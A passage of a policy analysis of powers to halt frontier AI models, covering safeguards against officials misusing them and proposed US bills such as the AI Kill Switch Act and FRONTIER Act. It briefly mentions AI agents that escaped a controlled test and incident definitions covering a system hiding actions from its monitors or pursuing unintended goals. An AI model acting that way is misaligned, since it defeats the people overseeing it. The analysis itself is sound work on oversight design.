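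How officials use the power matters more than how strong it is, because investors can accept a strict rule if the developer is able to obey it. In the earlier example, a careful developer faced a 2% chance of a halt from officials who mostly punished carelessness, and a 10% chance from arbitrary ones. Under officials who mostly punish carelessness, the $1.1 billion project still makes about $73 million after the developer spends $5 million on care. Under arbitrary officials, it would lose $10 million, so nobody builds it.

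The nearest AI evidence again concerns chips. Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge when Washington restricted its H20 chip in April 2025. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 17 November 2026 the company said it had stopped shipping its licensed data-centre chips to China, which had brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, and had left them out of its forecasts. Nvidia may have been giving up on income that governments can cut off, but it gave no reason, Washington had tightened its rules the day before, and Beijing had been discouraging buyers for most of the year.

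There are also signs that the effect is small. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* describes a study that found no impact from the recent controls. Big American technology companies' demand for Nvidia's chips was still strong five months after the Fable order, though nobody knows how much they would have bought without it. Land prices responded more clearly to a threat of regulation. List and colleagues found that plots fell in value when the government published a map of protected habitat, before it had restricted most of them individually. Lower investment isn't always a loss. If officials mainly halted dangerous models, investors would avoid projects the public doesn't want funded.

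### Which effects come from readiness itself?

A government can reduce some of these effects by using its power predictably. Others would remain even if every halt were fair.

| Effect | Seen in AI? | Main cause | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurrying | Among chip buyers | Warning before a power takes effect | Covering models already in training when officials announce the rule |
| Staying under a line | In chip design | A fixed public line | A movable line, backed by tests |
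| Telling officials less | A clear motive, no proven case | Readiness itself | Independent testing and time to fix reported faults |
| Moving out of reach | Among Chinese chip users | Both readiness and unpredictable use | Shared control, and reasons that foreign customers can check |
| Investing less | Possibly in chip sales to China | Unpredictable use | Published criteria for a halt |

The remedies can conflict. Investors and foreign customers want precise criteria, because after June they could only guess at the rules from individual cases. Precise criteria also tell developers exactly how far they can go without a review. Vague criteria avoid this but bring back the uncertainty that drives customers and investors away. Publishing the procedure while letting officials update the technical test might address both problems, provided that developers who passed the old test have time to meet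 the new one.

The timber case suggests a way to reduce both concealment and hurrying. In 1995 the US wildlife service introduced Safe Harbor agreements, under which a landowner protects the woodpeckers he already has and the government promises not to add restrictions if more arrive, so he has no reason to cut trees to keep them away. Lueck and Michael expect such policies to weaken the incentive to cut early, though their data end before the programme began. Officials could similarly promise not to punish a developer on the basis of a fault it reports promptly, as long as it fixes the fault. A developer that reported a dangerous model would still have to stop, so the promise could not be complete. The wildlife service was also promising only not to extend its own rules, whereas an AI office would have to make its promise binding on every other department with the power to halt a model.

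## Can safeguards deter misuse without delaying a justified halt?

A government that builds a power to stop AI can also limit how officials use it, for example by promising not to punish developers for faults they report. Most such safeguards make a halt harder to order, for honest officials as well as dishonest ones. A safeguard is worth having if it hinders halts ordered for ulterior motives more than it hinders justified ones.

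In the running example, an official who thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is dangerous expects to lose 54 less by halting it than by leaving it alone, so she would still halt it if a safeguard added any burden below 54. An official with a grudge, facing a model with only a 5% chance of being dangerous, halts it if she gains more than 6.5 from doing so. A safeguard that adds 10 to the burden of every order doesn't stop the first official, but it raises the gain the second one needs from 6.5 to 16.5.

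Delay alone fails the test. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance of doing its damage on any given day. If the estimated chance that the model is dangerous is 60%, a ten-day delay adds about 5.7 to the expected loss, but the official with a grudge loses almost nothing by waiting. Most safeguards that pass either require something a motivated official lacks, such as evidence that other people can check, or take effect after the halt has begun.

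### Safeguards that apply before the order

A published evidence standard sets out in advance which findings justify which restrictions. An official who already has the test results could write up her finding within hours. She would take much longer if the standard didn't cover the danger, so the standard needs an exception for new dangers, and an official intent on a halt will try to use that exception.

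An official who wants a halt can also keep running tests until one raises an alarm. If a test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, 14 independent tests have a 51% chance of producing at least one alarm. Officials could prevent this with little delay by disclosing every test they ran, including those the model passed. Secrecy is harder to deal with, because evidence about weapons or hacking often has to stay classified. The standard for a halt can still be public, but someone outside the official's chain of command has to see the evidence.

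An outside technical assessor could check the grounds for a halt. A full evaluation takes weeks, but a narrow question may take only a day or two. In June, an assessor could probably have checked that quickly whether other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. If even a day is too long to wait, the halt and the assessment could start together, and the order could lapse unless the assessor supports it within ten days.

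An official can get around an assessor by choosing a friendly one or by controlling the question. Almost any assessor will agree that a model can help a hacker, but the same assessor may say no if asked whether it helps more than the models already on sale. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, doubts that outsiders could replace the government's own reviewers because he thinks they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

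An equal-treatment rule would require officials who halt one model to halt every other model with the same dangerous ability. Suppose an official gains 15 by halting a disliked company's model and loses 15 by halting a favoured company's comparable one. Under the rule, the gain and loss cancel out, and her threshold for halting rises from below zero to about 11%, the same as a disinterested official's. No other safeguard limits the influence of both grudges and favouritism as much.

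Finding out which models are comparable could take weeks. Officials could avoid the delay by halting the first model at once, then extending the order to the others by a fixed date or explaining why not. The rule may also deter some justified halts, since an official who would take one model offline may hesitate to take down five. But if five models offer attackers the same help, stopping one achieves little. An official determined to single out one model would define the dangerous ability so narrowly that no other model has it. When an official told Axios in June that no other model matched Mythos, nobody outside the government could check the claim, because there was no published benchmark.

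Requiring consent from several bodies helps only if they are independent. Suppose each body independently approves 90% of justified halts and 30% of motivated ones. If two must agree, 81% of justified halts and 9% of motivated ones go ahead. Out of 100 halts of each kind, the second signature therefore stops 21 motivated halts and 9 justified ones. If three must agree, the shares fall to 73% and 3%, so the third signature stops about 8 more justified halts but only 6 more motivated ones.

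If the two bodies answer to the same president, the second will probably approve whatever the first does and add only delay. The delay might be a few hours if someone is on call, or months if a body is deadlocked or has no members. A president can also replace a member who refuses to approve. Officials may be tempted to ignore a demanding procedure, and consistent with this, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali found that unlawful emergencies were more common where a second chamber had to approve an emergency.

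### Safeguards that apply afterwards

Automatic expiry doesn't delay a halt, but it shifts the later paperwork from whoever wants to end the halt to whoever wants to continue it. In the running example, an official who must act to end a halt lifts it only when the chance of danger falls below about 7%. If the order expires unless she renews it, and renewing is a burden of 2 to her, she renews only when the chance is above 11%. A model with a 9% chance of being dangerous therefore stays offline without automatic expiry and comes back online with it.

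An expiry date doesn't prevent officials from using a halt as leverage, because a company may make commitments before the halt expires. Anthropic made its commitments to the government within eighteen days. Officials can also keep renewing a halt. Under American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than forty years later. A justified halt, however, may expire too soon if the danger persists but officials have no new evidence to offer.

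Court review after the fact doesn't slow a justified halt either, as long as the order stays in force during the review. It deters a motivated official only if the court rules before she gets what she wants. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, and almost six months passed before a court first set the designation aside. Commerce ended the June halt a week after a customer sued. An official can likewise withdraw an order before a court rules on it and keep the concessions. Judges would need short deadlines and permission to finish a case after the order is withdrawn.

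Requiring a judge's approval beforehand is a stronger check, but it takes time. American surveillance law offers a compromise. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let an official order a justified halt immediately, but an official with ulterior motives would still have to explain her decision to a court within a week.

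In theory, compensation meets the test best. If the government owes the company 10 whenever the danger turns out not to be real, its expected bill rises as the evidence weakens, from 4 for a halt at a 60% chance of danger to 9.5 at 5%. Compensation also corrects for an official's disregard of the damage a halt does to other people. With K at 2, her threshold for a halt is only 2%, and a bill equal to that damage raises it to 11%.

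Compensation for an unjustified halt would in practice come from the Treasury, so it may not deter an official with a grudge against the company. Taking the money from her agency's budget would discourage her, but it would also discourage a timid colleague who had good evidence for a halt. It is also hard to prove that a halted model was never dangerous, because it has no chance to do harm. A court could instead ask whether the evidence met the published standard, which would protect an official who made a reasonable mistake. But the government could still avoid paying by asking a company to withdraw its model "voluntarily", or by refusing to lift the order until the company gives up its claim.

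### Knowledge without a switch

Winter and Bullock's approach is to build offices that can test and report but can't stop anything. This could delay a justified halt longest, because Congress would have to pass a law first, which can take years. If the approach worked as intended, it would also block motivated halts completely.

In the United States, an approach based on knowledge alone would neither deter misuse nor delay a justified halt, because Commerce can already order a halt through an export-control letter. The approach therefore protects developers only if Congress also limits the older powers. Anthropic proposed such a limit in October, after being halted itself, in a draft bill circulated to lawmakers. BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, citing Politico, reports that the draft would bar every federal agency from halting a model on its own authority.

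Anthropic's draft would let Commerce ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, so it isn't purely a knowledge bill. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, through cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about such a danger. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the pay didn't depend on the results.

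Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects to both the high threshold and the payments. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but "weaker" than a competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's prior approval is a good safeguard against halts motivated by grudges, but how long it delays a justified halt depends on how fast the judge works. The draft would be much better with an emergency exception like the one in surveillance law.

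### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. It would apply to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices, if the company offers the system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read strictly, the revenue condition leaves out a model released this year, though the Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions annually.

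Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require these companies to be able to stop a system, cut off all its users, or suspend particular accounts or patterns of use. Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The department would also have to consider a graduated scheme, in which a company might slow a system, disable one ability or go back to an earlier version before shutting everything down. Such a scheme could make a halt much less damaging than the one in June, which cut off everybody.

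The Homeland Security Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a covered incident had occurred. She would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and the company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable. A company that ignored the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The limit for other violations would be $2 million a day, which is more than a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in on an average day.

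A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would have 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The department would report the order to Congress, but with no deadline. The order would have no expiry date, and the department would not have to compensate the company or treat a competitor's similar model the same way.

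The bill therefore does very little to delay a justified halt once there has been an incident. Its main protection against misuse is its definition of an incident, which is strict about timing and loose about severity. An event that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage qualifies, but so does a system hiding an action from its monitors or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, even when nobody is hurt. These harmless incidents can be useful early warnings, but they are common enough that an official could probably find one at any large developer and then choose which developer to punish.

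The power over individual accounts deserves more criticism than it has received. An emergency order could include suspending an account that the Secretary herself identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. She would need an incident to issue the order, but the suspended user wouldn't need to have caused it. The bill gives the company, but not the user, the right to petition and sue.

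*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the attack on Hugging Face and the Fable 5 episode, in which Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill fits neither case well. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the attack began in a test using a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being controlled when the agents escaped. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain the gap.

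The Fable 5 jailbreak doesn't seem to have been a covered incident, so the Homeland Security Secretary would probably have had no power to act. Commerce could still have sent the same letter, because the bill doesn't change export law.

Supporters make a commercial argument as well as a safety one. In the same announcement, Mark Beall, who leads the AI Policy Network, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that developers who can shut down their agents will win more customers. The announcement also cites a poll in which 86% of voters wanted developers to maintain a shutdown capability, but that result doesn't show how many of them want the Homeland Security Secretary to control it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, backed the bill but said that the risk of human extinction needs more work. The bill doesn't address the opposite criticism, Londoño's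 fear of political misuse.

### Stopping a release

Gottheimer's bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to review a model before release. The agency would also review substantial modifications, and would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk, a developer could go ahead without the agency's recommendations if the government missed its deadline.

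That deadline is a good safeguard against an official who wants to punish a developer by delaying its review, because she would have to write a recommendation that the developer could dispute. She could still recommend a change so expensive that it amounts to a ban. The deadline also creates a danger if the agency is short of staff. Every substantial modification needs its own review, so developers might submit six models when the agency can properly review only four in 60 days. Two models would then reach the public without a finished review, and they might not be the safe ones. Developers might even submit more modifications than they need.

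Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer. It covers more of what developers do. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent, and the order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days, but could be renewed. According to PolicyRisk, an unofficial summary, courts would have to handle enforcement cases quickly and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

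Of the bills in Congress, *The Frontier Act* comes closest to letting officials halt first and justify later, but its 45-day limit on provisional orders is long. The Fable 5 halt lasted eighteen days, so a Commerce Secretary could have done everything Lutnick did in June under a provisional order and never had to write a final finding. A limit of seven or ten days would barely slow an honest official, who needs the evidence for that finding anyway. The evidence standard is also weak. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which gives a judge little guidance on how likely the catastrophe has to be.

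| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground | If officials then do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | The order stays in force |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | The order lapses after 45 or 90 days |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency, before release | Dangerous cyber or weapons abilities | The developer may release the model |
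| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent danger of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | The model stays available |

A Senate draft cannot be compared because its text has not been published. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

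Blocking a release does less damage than taking a running model away from its customers, so a court could take a few weeks to review a blocked release without much harm to either side, unless the developer is small and needs the income to survive. Who runs the safety tests matters as much for preventing misuse as the right to sue, and the senators were still arguing over it. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. If those experts worked for the official who can block the model, a judge would have little independent evidence to weigh against the official's decision.

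### Who will hold the power

None of these bills had become law by early December. Everett and Gold reported on 29 September that the negotiators might not manage to introduce a bill before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had planned his own kill switch bill, but Stanciuc reported that senators expected no early movement on it or its rivals (*Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. He wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, when all unfinished bills lapse.

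Democrats then take control of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lieu becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat, while Thune and Cruz lose the positions from which they ran the Senate talks. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

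The Democrats still won't control the officials who give the orders. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump, who remains in office until January 2029, has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. If every member voted, overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

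If Democrats succeeded in passing the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would get the power to halt AI. That is currently Lutnick, who signed the June order. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions. Democrats would be giving a new power to a man they distrust, serving a president who says he will never stifle AI. Lutnick might use it against a company the administration dislikes, or fail to use it when a model is dangerous.

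Republicans face the same uncertainty after 2028. A Republican who votes for an emergency power today to stop a runaway hacking agent may see a later administration use it to stop AI development much more broadly. That is no longer a fringe position. Crowell & Moring note that an incoming Democratic senator, Abdul El-Sayed, wants to ban AI systems that design more capable ones, and that an incoming representative, William Lawrence, has called for a pause on AI development. The June order relied partly on a statute that Congress passed in 2018, years before chatbots could find flaws in software.

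Whether a safeguard is worth having depends partly on how often officials would misuse the power to halt. Suppose a second signature from an independent body delays a justified halt by one day, and a dangerous model has a 5% chance of doing its damage that day. If the model is judged 60% likely to be dangerous, the delay adds 3 to the expected damage. Suppose the signature also prevents half of all motivated halts, each of which would do 10 in damage. It then prevents an average of 5 per attempt, so it is worth requiring if there are more than three motivated attempts for every five justified halts. Lawmakers who trust the current officials will assume there are almost no motivated attempts and leave the second signature out. They have much less reason to leave out short expiry dates, or a rule that officials must go to a judge within a week, because neither delays the first order.
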